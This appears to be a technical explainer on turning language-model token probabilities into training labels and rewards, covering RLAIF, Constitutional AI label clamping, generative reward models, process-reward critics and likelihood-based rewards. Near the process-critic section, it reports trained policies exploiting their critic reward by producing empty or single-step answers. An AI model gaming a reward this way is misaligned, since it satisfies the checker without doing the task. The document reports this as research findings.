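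Part of that 0.90 may come from the order of the answers. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, gave three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 the same pairs of summaries twice, reversing the order the second time. The largest model picked the same position both times on 18% of pairs, the next on 21% and the smallest on 56%. When the largest model did this, it nearly always picked the first position, while the two smaller models more often picked the second.

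Lee and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the two probabilities. If an answer gets 0.90 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, its label is 0.75.

This average also pulls labels towards 0.5. Suppose that coming first adds a fixed amount to an answer's log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Averaging the log-odds of the two readings would cancel that amount exactly, but averaging the probabilities does not. Readings of 0.99 and 0.20 average to 0.60, whereas their average log-odds correspond to 0.83. The pull offsets some overconfidence, but its size depends on the judge's position bias, not on how often the judge is right.

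The reward model gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$. RLHF normally assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is $\sigma(\Delta)$. Here $\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ is the margin between the scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With a soft label $q$ for $y_1$, the training loss is the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

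The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - q$, so the loss is lowest when $\Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. For a label of $q = 0.75$, that margin is 1.10. With a hard label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so only the other training pairs and the end of training keep the margin finite.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic used this method to label harmlessness in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers collected pairs of answers to 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. A pretrained model judged each pair, using a prompt that contained some solved examples and one of 16 principles, chosen at random. The researchers mixed the resulting soft labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained one reward model on the combined data, and trained the policy against it.

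Bai and colleagues report that soft labels led to much better results than labels rounded to 0 or 1, but they describe this as a qualitative impression and give no figures. They suspected that soft labels worked better because the pretrained judge was fairly well calibrated, and its probabilities did roughly match its accuracy on their test comparisons.

They then had the judge reason in writing before its verdict. This pushed nearly all the probabilities close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning usually states which response is better. Policies trained with these probabilities as labels gave more extreme responses. Clamping the labels to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more, so they used the narrower range for their main results. To human raters, the policy trained with reasoning and clamped labels seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one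 trained with plain soft labels.

Anthropic also used a different model as the reasoning judge, one post-trained with RLHF, because it wrote better reasoning. Some of the extreme probabilities may therefore come from the model rather than the written reasoning. A year later, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) went back to a pretrained judge that wrote no reasoning, and used its plain normalised probabilities as labels to train reward models against traits such as a stated desire for power.

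### RLAIF against human labels

Lee and colleagues compared a judge's labels with human labels in otherwise identical training, which Bai and colleagues had not done. Lee and colleagues called training on the judge's labels reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Their judge was the largest PaLM 2 model, with instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the judge wrote a rationale, and they then used a second prompt to get its probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2". For harmlessness, the judge saw two solved examples and gave these probabilities without writing a rationale. The policy and the reward model both started from the smallest PaLM 2 model.

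In 71% of comparisons, human raters preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to those of the SFT model it started from. The figure was 73% for a policy trained on human labels (RLHF). Both policies wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, and correcting for length reduced the figures to 59% and 61%. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64% without a length correction. On prompts that invite harmful replies, raters judged 88% of the RLAIF policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT.

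For summaries and helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues got these results from a reasoning judge without clamping its probabilities. Averaging over both orders of the answers probably had some of the same effect as a clamp. When a near-certain verdict flips with the order, the two probabilities average to about 0.5, so the reward model learns almost nothing from the pair about which answer is better.

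Averaging the judge's probabilities over several samples of its reasoning also softens the labels. Bai and colleagues found that averaging five samples made the judge slightly more accurate, but Lee and colleagues found that sampling always reduced agreement with human preferences. Both groups checked only which answer got more than half the probability, so neither result shows whether the averaged labels were better calibrated.

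### Using the judge's score as the reward

Lee and colleagues' direct RLAIF leaves out the reward model, and with it the loss of accuracy as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. During training, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the probability-weighted score

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \cdot P(i \mid x, y)$$

which they then rescale to lie between −1 and 1. If the judge puts 0.6 on 8 and 0.4 on 7, the score is 7.6, and the rescaled reward is 0.47.

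With the smallest PaLM 2 as judge, raters preferred direct RLAIF to the SFT model on 74% of summaries. The figure was 68% for a policy trained with a reward model fitted to the same judge's labels. When the two were compared with each other, raters preferred direct RLAIF 60% of the time, or 56% after the correction for length. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the initial policy were the same checkpoint, and the trained policy still beat the initial one 66% of the time. Direct RLAIF requires a call to the judge for every answer the policy writes, which is why Lee and colleagues used a small judge.

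The weighted score is central to G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading text. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the judge first writes out its evaluation steps. The developer then reads the probabilities of the scores 1 to 5, normalises them and uses them to take a weighted average of the scores. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the same kind of average on a scale of 0 to 100, but its formula doesn't divide by the total probability of the number tokens. If those tokens hold only 90% of the probability, an answer that deserves 80 gets 72.

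Some providers return probabilities for only the few most probable tokens. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) uses the top five, gives every missing score a probability of zero, and keeps the reply short so that the first score is the final one. If no token probabilities are available, the developer can sample the score many times. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) draws 20 scores at temperature 1. If single scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the mean of 20 has a standard error of 0.22, which is too large to separate answers of similar quality.

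Written reasoning causes the same problem here as in comparisons. *G-VEval* (2024), a method for grading image and video captions, defines the proper score as an average over all the reasons the judge might give. In practice it uses a single reason, because the expected score hardly varied between reasons in its experiments. A developer can check whether the same is true of their own judge by scoring a few dozen answers several times each.

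### Generative reward models

Another option is to train the judge itself on preference data and keep its verdict in the form of a token. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write the letter of the preferred answer. The loss is the log loss on that letter, so training moves its probability towards the observed frequency of such preferences. To get a reward, they propose comparing each answer with a reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$ and taking the log-odds:

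$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p(y \succ y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)}{1 - p(y \succ y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)}$$

The formula is the Bradley–Terry model solved for the difference in scores. A probability of 0.75 gives a reward of 1.10, and 0.99 gives 4.60.

Before training, the model picked the preferred answer on 52% of a general instruction-following set when it gave only a letter, and on 68% when it reasoned first. After training, the letter-only judge reached 73% to 74%, about the same as a conventional reward model. Mahan and colleagues also used DPO to train a judge on its own reasoning, with reasoning that led to correct verdicts as the preferred text. This judge matched the others on the same set and did best on RewardBench, a separate test, scoring 81.9% against 78.9% for the letter-only judge.

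The gap widened when the training data covered only mathematics, code and logic. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the conventional reward model did worse than chance and the letter-only judge got 70.8%. The untrained judge got 76.6% by reasoning, and the DPO-trained judge got 87.2%. Log loss had fitted the letter's probability to the training set, and that fit helps little on other kinds of question. The DPO-trained judge transferred best, but DPO tends to damage calibration, so a developer who uses that judge for its accuracy will probably need to correct its probabilities.

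Mahan and colleagues took a majority vote over 32 samples for these scores, and they note that the vote share can serve as the preference probability. A vote of 32 to 0 then gives infinite log-odds, and so an infinite reward. Adding half a vote to each side reduces the reward to 4.2. The experiments measured only accuracy, so they do not show how a policy would behave when trained on such rewards.

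The judges in these projects date from 2022 to 2024 and were far weaker than current models, so the reported win rates and accuracies are out of date, but the formulas are still in use. *Semantic Containment* uses weighted scores from GPT-4o for evaluation rather than training. Work on training in 2026 includes critics that assess reasoning one step at a time, and some of them learn from token probabilities.

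### What an overconfident judge does to the policy

Suppose that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p$, and write $\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the true log-odds. Suppose also that the judge is overconfident in a regular way, so that its log-odds are always $k\ell$ with $k$ above 1. A reward model that fits these labels fully has a margin of $k\ell$. In the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, $Z(x)$ cancels when one answer's probability is divided by the other's:

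$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\, e^{k\ell/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\, e^{\ell/(\beta/k)}$$

The policy is exactly the one that a calibrated judge would produce with $\beta$ divided by $k$.

Suppose the true preference is 0.70 and $k = 2.5$, the temperature Kadavath and colleagues needed to recalibrate their RLHF policy. The log-odds rise from 0.85 to 2.12, and the label becomes 0.89. If the reference model writes both answers equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the policy writes the better answer 89% of the time instead of 70%. Setting $\beta$ to 2.5 brings it back to 70%.

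A uniform error of this kind is therefore harmless if the developer tunes $\beta$ anyway. Trying several values and keeping the best policy compensates for $k$ without measuring it. GRPO may not need this compensation, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels $k$.

No single value of $\beta$ can correct an error that varies between questions. Suppose the true preference is 0.70 on both medical and legal questions, but $k$ is 1 for medicine and 4 for law. With $\beta = 1$, the policy writes the better answer 70% of the time in medicine and 97% in law. Raising $\beta$ to 4 lowers law to the correct 70% but also lowers medicine to 55%. The same problem can arise if the judge is more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones.

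If a judge is more overconfident about some qualities than others, the reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every label favours the better answer. Suppose the reward model learns about accuracy and politeness from separate sets of pairs, each differing only in that quality. The true log-odds are 1.0 in favour of the more accurate answer and 0.6 in favour of the more polite one. The judge is calibrated on accuracy but doubles the log-odds on politeness, to 1.2. The policy then writes one answer that is more accurate and another that is more polite. If the effects of the two qualities are additive, the more accurate answer should score 0.4 higher, but the reward model scores it 0.2 lower.

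A similar distortion can arise when a developer mixes a judge's labels with human ones, as Bai and colleagues did. If $k$ applies only to the judge's harmlessness labels, the reward model overweights harmlessness relative to helpfulness. Adjusting $\beta$ doesn't correct this, because it scales both together.

The equivalence with $\beta$ holds when the reward is a log-odds, as it is for fitted Bradley–Terry scores and Mahan and colleagues' formula, but not when the reward is the probability itself. In that case, overconfidence widens the gaps between probabilities near 0.5 and shrinks the gaps between those near 1. With $k = 2.5$, probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 become 0.50 and 0.73, while 0.90 and 0.97 become 0.996 and 0.9998. G-Eval scores behave the same way whenever the probability is split between two neighbouring scores.

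Converting the probabilities to log-odds restores the simple scaling but changes what the policy maximises. The average of calibrated probabilities is the expected share of right answers, while the average of log-odds can rise a lot when one answer that is already very likely to be right becomes slightly more likely. Log-odds also have no upper limit, so they need a cap.

### What the clamp discards

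Constitutional AI's clamp turns a label of 0.97 into 0.60, which cuts the log-odds from 3.48 to 0.41. It leaves a label of 0.55, with log-odds of 0.20, unchanged. The target margin for the pair labeled 0.97 is therefore 17 times that for the pair labeled 0.55 before the clamp, and twice as large after it. For labels as extreme as 0.97, this is like raising $\beta$ by a factor of more than eight.

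The clamp removes all differences among labels beyond each limit. Labels of 0.62 and 0.9999 both become 0.60, which shows only which option the judge preferred. This loses little information if the judge reasoned first, because nearly all its labels were close to 0 or 1 and the differences among them meant little. The clamp loses much more information from the graded labels of a calibrated pretrained judge.

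The reward model can recover some information about the strength of a preference from disagreement among labels. Suppose that, among many similar pairs, the judge favours the politer answer 80% of the time. The clamped labels then average $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$, and a reward model that cannot memorise individual pairs will learn to predict about that value. If the judge is evenly divided, the average is 0.50. Drawing a different principle for each pair probably helps, because it makes the judge's labels vary on debatable pairs.

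However, the clamp does not calibrate the labels. If a judge picks the right answer on 80% of pairs, the calibrated constant label for its choices is 0.80, so 0.60 is underconfident. The narrow range may have worked best for Bai and colleagues because it reduced the weight of harmlessness relative to the human helpfulness labels, or because it slowed the policy's drift towards extreme responses. A developer with a few hundred human labels can instead fit a correction to the judge's probabilities, which keeps any differences in confidence between pairs.

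### Critics of reasoning steps

A process reward model is a critic that scores each step of a solution, so its training data needs a label for every step. Human labels for each step are very expensive, so developers look for a cheaper source. One option is a judge's token probabilities that a step is correct, but these may be miscalibrated. Another is to continue the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the known answer. Overconfident verdict tokens cannot distort this frequency, but it measures how often the continuations reach the answer, not whether the step is correct.

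Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use token probabilities and no known answers. They insert a "+" after each step that they suppose to be right and a "−" after the first one they suppose to be wrong, and read the probability that a language model gives to each mark. For a solution with $T$ steps, the score of the hypothesis that the first error is at step $j$ is

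$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+}$$

For the hypothesis of no error, the sum runs over all the steps and the first term drops out. Suppose a solution has three steps and the "+" probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The probability that the first error is at step 3 is $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.50$. The probability is 0.10 for step 1, 0.18 for step 2 and 0.22 for no error.

Gadetsky and colleagues score about 13 solutions in one long prompt, so that the labels on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. But a run of identical labels makes the next identical label more probable, so the total score became spuriously high when every solution was labeled as having its first error at step 1, or when every solution was labeled as having no error. They subtract a penalty when these two patterns make up more than about three quarters of a batch.

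The critic is a LoRA version of the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They train it by reinforcement learning to choose error positions $j$ with a high score $S(j)$, plus a bonus of strength $\gamma$ for keeping its distribution spread out. If each solution were scored alone, the optimal critic would give position $j$ a probability proportional to $e^{S(j)/\gamma}$, which is the judge's distribution at temperature $\gamma$. They chose $\gamma = 3$, which would lower the judge's probability for step 3 from 0.50 to 0.33. An overconfident judge, with log probabilities $k$ times too large, would have the same effect as dividing $\gamma$ by $k$. With $\gamma = 1$ the critic became almost certain of single positions within 400 updates, and with $\gamma = 9$ its distribution stayed nearly uniform.

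*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) estimates confidence by repeated sampling. A model called the completer continues the solution eight times from each step, and the confidence $c_t$ is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. The usual rule labels a step correct if at least one continuation does. Ding and colleagues found that these labels place the first error too early when a weak completer fails after correct steps, and too late when a strong completer repairs mistakes.

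They therefore also measure how often the completer solves the whole question from scratch, $SC(q)$, and divide by it:

$$\hat y_t = \min\!\left(\frac{c_t}{SC(q)},\, 1\right)$$

If three of eight continuations succeed, $c_t$ is 0.375. If the completer solves the question 40% of the time, dividing by that rate gives a label of 0.94, because the step has hardly reduced its chances. If it solves the question 90% of the time, the label is 0.42 and the step looks suspicious. Division also magnifies sampling noise. With eight continuations, the standard error is 0.17, which becomes 0.43 after division by 0.4. This is another reason to leave out questions that the completer rarely solves, as Ding and colleagues do.

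They apply this soft label only near the first apparent error, starting two steps before it, and keep hard labels for earlier steps. Using only hard labels or only soft labels did worse. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, soft labels clearly did better than hard ones. The likely reason for the difference is that $c_t$ measures the completer's chance of success, so a soft label far from an error mostly reflects the difficulty of the question.

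Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, combine the two sources. Their first labels come from repeated sampling, with eight continuations per step. A judge then reads the successful continuations and discounts any that succeeded by correcting the step in question. They train a critic on the result and let it revise its own labels. The critic's confidence $r_t$ is a token probability, the weight it gives to a special token for "right" against one for "wrong". The new label is

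$$\tilde y_t' = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } |r_t - \tilde y_t| > \delta \\ \tilde y_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They repeat the cycle three times, with $\delta$ falling from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1.

With an overconfident critic, this rule leaves some labels unchanged that it should soften and moves others too far. Suppose a step has the label 1 and a calibrated critic would give it 0.8. At $\delta = 0.1$ the rule should soften the label to 0.8, but a critic with $k = 2.5$ gives 0.97, so the label stays at 1. If the calibrated value were 0.25, the overconfident critic would change the label to 0.06 instead of 0.25. Labels therefore stay close to 0 or 1, and the next critic learns from them to give extreme probabilities too.

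Xie and colleagues justify the rule by saying that few wrong labels remain after the filtering, so strong disagreement probably means a bad label. But in their own check, using the models that built the training set, the filtered labels agreed with human ones on only about 69% of steps. The revisions still helped, perhaps because a critic trained on many noisy labels averages out some of the noise.

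The table gives results on ProcessBench, which tests whether a critic finds the first error in a mathematical solution. F1 is the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, averaged here over four problem sets.

| Critic | Source of confidence | Baseline | Baseline F1 | Critic's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadetsky and colleagues | Token probabilities | Same model judging each solution alone | 37 | 48 |
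| Ding and colleagues | Repeated sampling | Untrained 7B model as judge | 20 | 59 |
| Xie and colleagues | Repeated sampling, then token probabilities | Critic trained on unfiltered sampling labels | 30 | 57 |

The gains can't be compared because the baselines differ too much. Ding and colleagues started with a model that had not been trained as a critic, so most of their 39-point gain could come from training on step labels of any kind. A critic trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, scored 56.5.

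Finding errors is useful if it leads to better answers, but the gains in two tests were small. When Xie and colleagues' critic chose the best of eight answers from a 14-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 75.8% for taking the most common answer. The gain was somewhat larger for Ding and colleagues' critic in a similar test, at 70.1% compared with 68.7%.

Gadetsky and colleagues' unsupervised critic had the lowest F1 of the three, but they also used it as the reward for training policies. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained about 4 points more, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, than with a program that checked the final answer. They also trained a second critic on human labels for the same solutions. The 7-billion-parameter Math policy learned to exploit this supervised critic within 50 updates, but showed no sign of exploiting the unsupervised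 one by the end of training. A general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B policy exploited both, producing empty answers after about 30 updates with the supervised critic and single-step answers after about 100 with the unsupervised one. Gadetsky and colleagues have not established why the unsupervised critic takes longer to exploit.

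## Rewarding reasoning by the probability of a known answer

Many datasets have a reference answer for every question but no program that can check a new answer against it. The reference for a chemistry question might be "it speeds up the reaction", which a policy could word in dozens of ways. A developer could pay for a judge to compare each answer with the reference, but it is cheaper to use the policy's own probability of the reference answer as the reward.

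The policy reads a question $x$ and writes some reasoning $z$ and an answer. The training software deletes that answer, puts the reference answer $a^*$ in its place, and runs the policy once over the whole text. This gives a probability for each of the $n$ tokens in the reference answer:

$$c_t = \pi(a^*_t \mid x, z, a^*_{<t})$$

Reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable gets a higher reward. The extra pass takes little time because the policy doesn't have to generate anything. In *NOVER* (2025), one method of this kind, it accounts for about 5% of the training time. The methods differ mainly in how they turn $c_1, \dots, c_n$ into a single number.

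### The product of the token probabilities

VeriFree, from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, uses the probability of the whole answer:

$$R_{\text{VeriFree}} = \prod_{t=1}^{n} c_t = \pi(a^* \mid x, z)$$

If only one string $a^*$ counts as correct, the policy writes it after reasoning $z$ with probability $\pi(a^* \mid x, z)$. This is also the expected value of a reward that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so VeriFree has the same objective as RLVR with exact matching, but its reward is less noisy. For reasoning that leaves a 30% chance of the right answer, the 0/1 reward has a standard deviation of 0.46, while VeriFree's reward is always 0.3.

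This holds no matter how miscalibrated the policy is. A policy that gives the reference answer a probability of 0.99 writes it 99% of the time when sampled at temperature 1, and the dataset determines whether the answer is right. By contrast, a judge's probability of 0.99 for "yes" is an estimate of whether something is true, and the estimate can be wrong.

The gradient for a group of $G$ pieces of reasoning has two parts:

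$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[A_i\,\nabla \log \pi(z_i \mid x) + R_i\,\nabla \log \pi(a^* \mid x, z_i)\Big]$$

Here $A_i$ is the reward minus the average reward of the other pieces of reasoning in the group. The first part reinforces reasoning that leads to the reference answer. The second is SFT on the reference answer, weighted by $R_i$. The weight matters when the reasoning is bad. If the reasoning ends in "a total of 7 apples" and the reference answer is 6, unweighted SFT would teach the policy to write 6 after an argument for 7.

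Where the reference answer joins the reasoning, a tokenizer may merge the last character of the tag that opens the answer with the first character of the answer, so the same tag can split into different tokens depending on the answer. Zhou and colleagues cut the reasoning just before the tag's closing bracket. Training was unstable when they cut after the full tag.

Zhou and colleagues took pretrained Qwen3 models and trained them on about 61,000 questions, all with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 65.9% when a separate 1.5-billion-parameter verifier model supplied the reward. The two methods performed equally well at 1.7 billion parameters.

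### Means and logarithms

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, object that the product depends too much on single tokens. They use the mean token probability instead:

$$R_{\text{RLPR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} c_t$$

A third option is the log probability, $R_{\log} = \sum_t \log c_t$. Yu and colleagues illustrate their objection with two sets of token probabilities that differ only in the first token:

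| Reward | (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) | (0.05, 0.7, 0.9) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.0063 | 0.0315 | 0.025 |
| Mean | 0.537 | 0.550 | 0.013 |
| Log probability | −5.07 | −3.46 | 1.61 |

Suppose the first token's probability should be 0.05, but the policy gives it 0.01. Proportionally, this error distorts the product most, making the reward five times too small. But advantages depend on differences between rewards, and the error distorts those most under the log probability. If the group also includes a third piece of reasoning that gives the first token a probability of 0.5 and the other tokens the same probabilities as before, the gap between 0.01 and 0.05 is 8% of the group's range under both the product and the mean, but 41% under the log.

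The product and the mean agree here because the other tokens' probabilities are fixed. When those vary, a low probability on the first token shrinks the effect of their differences on the product but not on the mean. The formula in Yu and colleagues' comparison is actually the $n$-th root of the product, which gives 0.18 and 0.32, a milder distortion than their example suggests.

RLPR adds two corrections. For debiasing, the software also computes the score $r'$ of the reference answer with no reasoning before it, and the reward becomes

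$$\hat r = \mathrm{clip}(r - r',\, 0,\, 1)$$

If $r'$ is 0.50, scores of 0.40, 0.48, 0.60 and 0.70 become 0, 0, 0.10 and 0.20. Subtracting $r'$ alone would have no effect, because it is the same for every answer to a question and cancels in the advantage. Clipping does change the advantages, because it gives a reward of zero to all reasoning that is no better than no reasoning. The second correction drops questions whose rewards have a low standard deviation, because dividing by it would mostly magnify noise. The threshold for dropping them follows a moving average during training.

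Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLPR and tested it on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems. It scored 55.4%, compared with 52.7% without debiasing and 52.5% without filtering. Using the likelihood instead of the mean lowered the score to 33.5%, below the 41.4% the model scored before this training. Their training data had no limit on answer length, so this is a harsher test of the likelihood than Zhou and colleagues' test with short answers.

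### Does the reward favour right answers?

Yu and colleagues also checked their reward against human labels. They took questions from a general dataset and a mathematical one, sampled eight responses to each question, and had people mark the responses as right or wrong. They kept 50 questions from each dataset that had both right and wrong responses, and computed AUROC separately for each question, because group-relative training compares responses to the same question.

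A rule-based checker scored 0.95 on mathematics but 0.61 on general questions, where it rejected correct answers in unfamiliar wording. A trained verifier model scored 0.92 and 0.69. The mean token probability scored higher than the verifier by at least 2% on mathematics and 20% on general questions, even when a model with only half a billion parameters computed it. The reward had almost no correlation with response length (−0.06 on average).

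With 50 questions per dataset, small differences between models could be due to chance, but the gap on general questions is large. The test used responses from a model that had not trained on this reward, so it can't show whether the ranking would hold after a policy learns to raise the score.

### Comparing the rewards in one setup

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, ran the most systematic comparison. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on two sets of math problems with short answers, MATH and DeepScaleR, and two sets with long answers. For the short-answer sets, they sampled 32 pieces of reasoning per question and ran each experiment with two random seeds. They measured accuracy with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and with sampling at temperature 1.

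They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log probability per token of the reference answer. A perplexity of 1 means the policy gave every reference token a probability of 1. The table gives the results for Qwen on MATH.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Accuracy at temperature 1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 reward | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.3 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.9 |
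| Mean token probability (as in RLPR) | 57.4% | 47.3% | 2.0 |
| Log probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.6 |
| SFT without reasoning | 18.3% | 12.0% | 2.0 |

With greedy decoding, the four rewards are within 1.6 points of each other. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that every probability-based reward beat the 0/1 reward at this group size, but on DeepScaleR their Qwen policy scored 37.9% with the log reward and 38.3% with the 0/1 reward. Their 0/1 baseline actually gives 100 for a right answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for anything else.

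Sampling answers at temperature 1 instead of decoding greedily reverses the accuracy ranking of the 0/1, probability and log rewards. The log reward falls from first to last, 11 points behind the 0/1 reward. A developer who picks a reward by accuracy will therefore make a different choice depending on the decoding method.

### Why the log reward penalises confident errors

Raising the probability of the reference answer from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds 0.0099 to a probability reward and 4.6 to a log reward. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 0.09 to either. When a policy assigns nearly all its probability to a wrong answer, shifting a little of it to the reference answer therefore barely increases a probability reward but increases a log reward more than almost any other change would.

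In the earlier set of questions that a policy cannot tell apart, answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. A probability reward, like a 0/1 reward, is highest on average when the policy always writes A. The log reward, which is minus the log loss on the reference answer, encourages calibration because it is highest on average when the policy writes A with probability 0.6.

This also explains much of the lower accuracy at temperature 1. With greedy decoding, both policies in the example write A and are right 60% of the time. When sampled, the calibrated policy writes B on 40% of questions, so its accuracy falls to $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$, while the certain policy stays at 60%. The drop comes from keeping some probability on alternatives, and a developer can avoid it by decoding at a lower temperature.

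Kwiatkowski and colleagues averaged the probability of the reference answer over 32 chains of reasoning. This lowered perplexity from 5.9 to 2.8 for the Qwen policy trained with the probability reward, but only from 1.6 to 1.5 for the policy trained with the log-probability reward. Averaging helps the first policy more because it puts nearly all its probability on one answer after each chain, and that answer varies between chains, while the log-trained policy already spreads its probability more widely after a single chain.

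Perplexity reflects both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not measure ECE. The log-trained policy is clearly less prone to extreme errors, but a developer who wants to use its probabilities should still measure their calibration.

### Long answers

A probability reward provides almost no training signal when the reference answer is long. Before training, Qwen gave the tokens of reference proofs an average log probability of −1.18, or a probability of about 0.31 per token. At that rate, a 200-token proof has a probability of about $10^{-103}$. The reward is then practically zero for every piece of reasoning, so both parts of the VeriFree gradient vanish. Using the log probability as the reward keeps the differences usable, since the same proof has a log probability of −237 and better reasoning might raise it to −230.

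Dividing by the group's standard deviation would restore the tiny differences in the first part of the gradient to a normal size. But products of hundreds of token probabilities differ by huge factors (a gap of 7 in log probability is a factor of about 1,100), so the best piece of reasoning in a group would usually get nearly all the reward.

JEPO, from Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, takes the log after averaging over the group:

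$$R_{\text{JEPO}} = \log\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \pi(a^* \mid x, z_i)\right)$$

The purpose is to train the probability of the reference answer over all the reasoning that the policy might write. The average of the logs is always at or below the log of that probability, by Jensen's inequality, and the log of a group mean comes closer as $G$ grows. All members of the group share this reward, so the advantage of $z_i$ is the amount by which the reward would fall without it:

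$$A_i = R_{\text{JEPO}} - \log\left(\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \pi(a^* \mid x, z_j)\right)$$

Suppose four pieces of reasoning give the reference answer probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0001. If each advantage is the log probability minus the average log probability of the other three, the advantages are 3.7, 1.8, 1.8 and −7.4, so the worst piece dominates the update. JEPO's advantages are 0.81, −0.11, −0.11 and −0.29. Like a probability reward, JEPO concentrates on the best piece, but its advantages would stay the same if all four probabilities were a million times smaller.

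Tang and colleagues found that JEPO matched RLVR on MATH with Llama 3.1 models. On mathematical proofs, it gave held-out reference proofs a higher probability than SFT did. Training on proofs needed full weight on the SFT part of the gradient, whereas short answers did best with a weight of 0.01 or less. JEPO failed on proofs when Tang and colleagues divided each log probability by the answer's length. If two pieces of reasoning give a 200-token proof log probabilities that differ by 10, the probabilities differ by a factor of 22,000. Dividing by length reduces that factor to 1.05, so the two contribute almost equally to the group mean.

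For the plain log reward, dividing by the answer's length only changes how much each question counts, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that it made little difference. With groups of four, they also found that JEPO had no strong advantage over the plain log reward in greedy accuracy.

### Reasoning that shrinks to nothing

On long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the log reward worked only as well as SFT, and that it got there by removing the reasoning. These are their results for Qwen on proofs, where the lengths include a few formatting tokens:

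| Training | Perplexity | Reasoning length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 226 |
| Probability | 3.27 | 225 |
| Mean token probability | 2.78 | 10 |
| Log probability | 2.77 | 5 |
| JEPO | 2.78 | 14 |
| SFT without reasoning | 2.77 | 5 |

The reasoning starts to shrink because it initially makes the reference answer less probable. Before training, the Llama model gave the reference answer a higher probability directly after the question than after its own reasoning. Among 1,000 samples of reasoning for the same question, longer ones tended to give lower log probabilities, so the log reward favours short reasoning from the first update. On MATH, the reasoning shrank at first and then recovered to about 380 tokens for Qwen, presumably because a short final answer depends on the working before it.

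Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse. A stronger KL penalty and a penalty on short reasoning both kept the reasoning from shrinking but made the reference answers less probable. They also gave the model a warm start by training it to predict reference answers after its own untrained reasoning. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the result was still no better than SFT.

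They have no complete explanation. One possibility is that it takes much longer to learn which parts of a long piece of reasoning help. Another is that a long answer gives the model enough room to work things out in its internal layers as it writes. Tang and colleagues, whose JEPO policy did beat SFT on proofs, trained about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. A developer should track reasoning length during training, since perplexity can fall even when the policy has stopped reasoning.

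*NOVER* handles length explicitly. It computes a perplexity for the reference answer in which the average log probability is also divided by $1 + \log|z|$, where $|z|$ is the number of reasoning tokens:

$$P = \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_t \log c_t}{n\,(1 + \log |z|)}\right)$$

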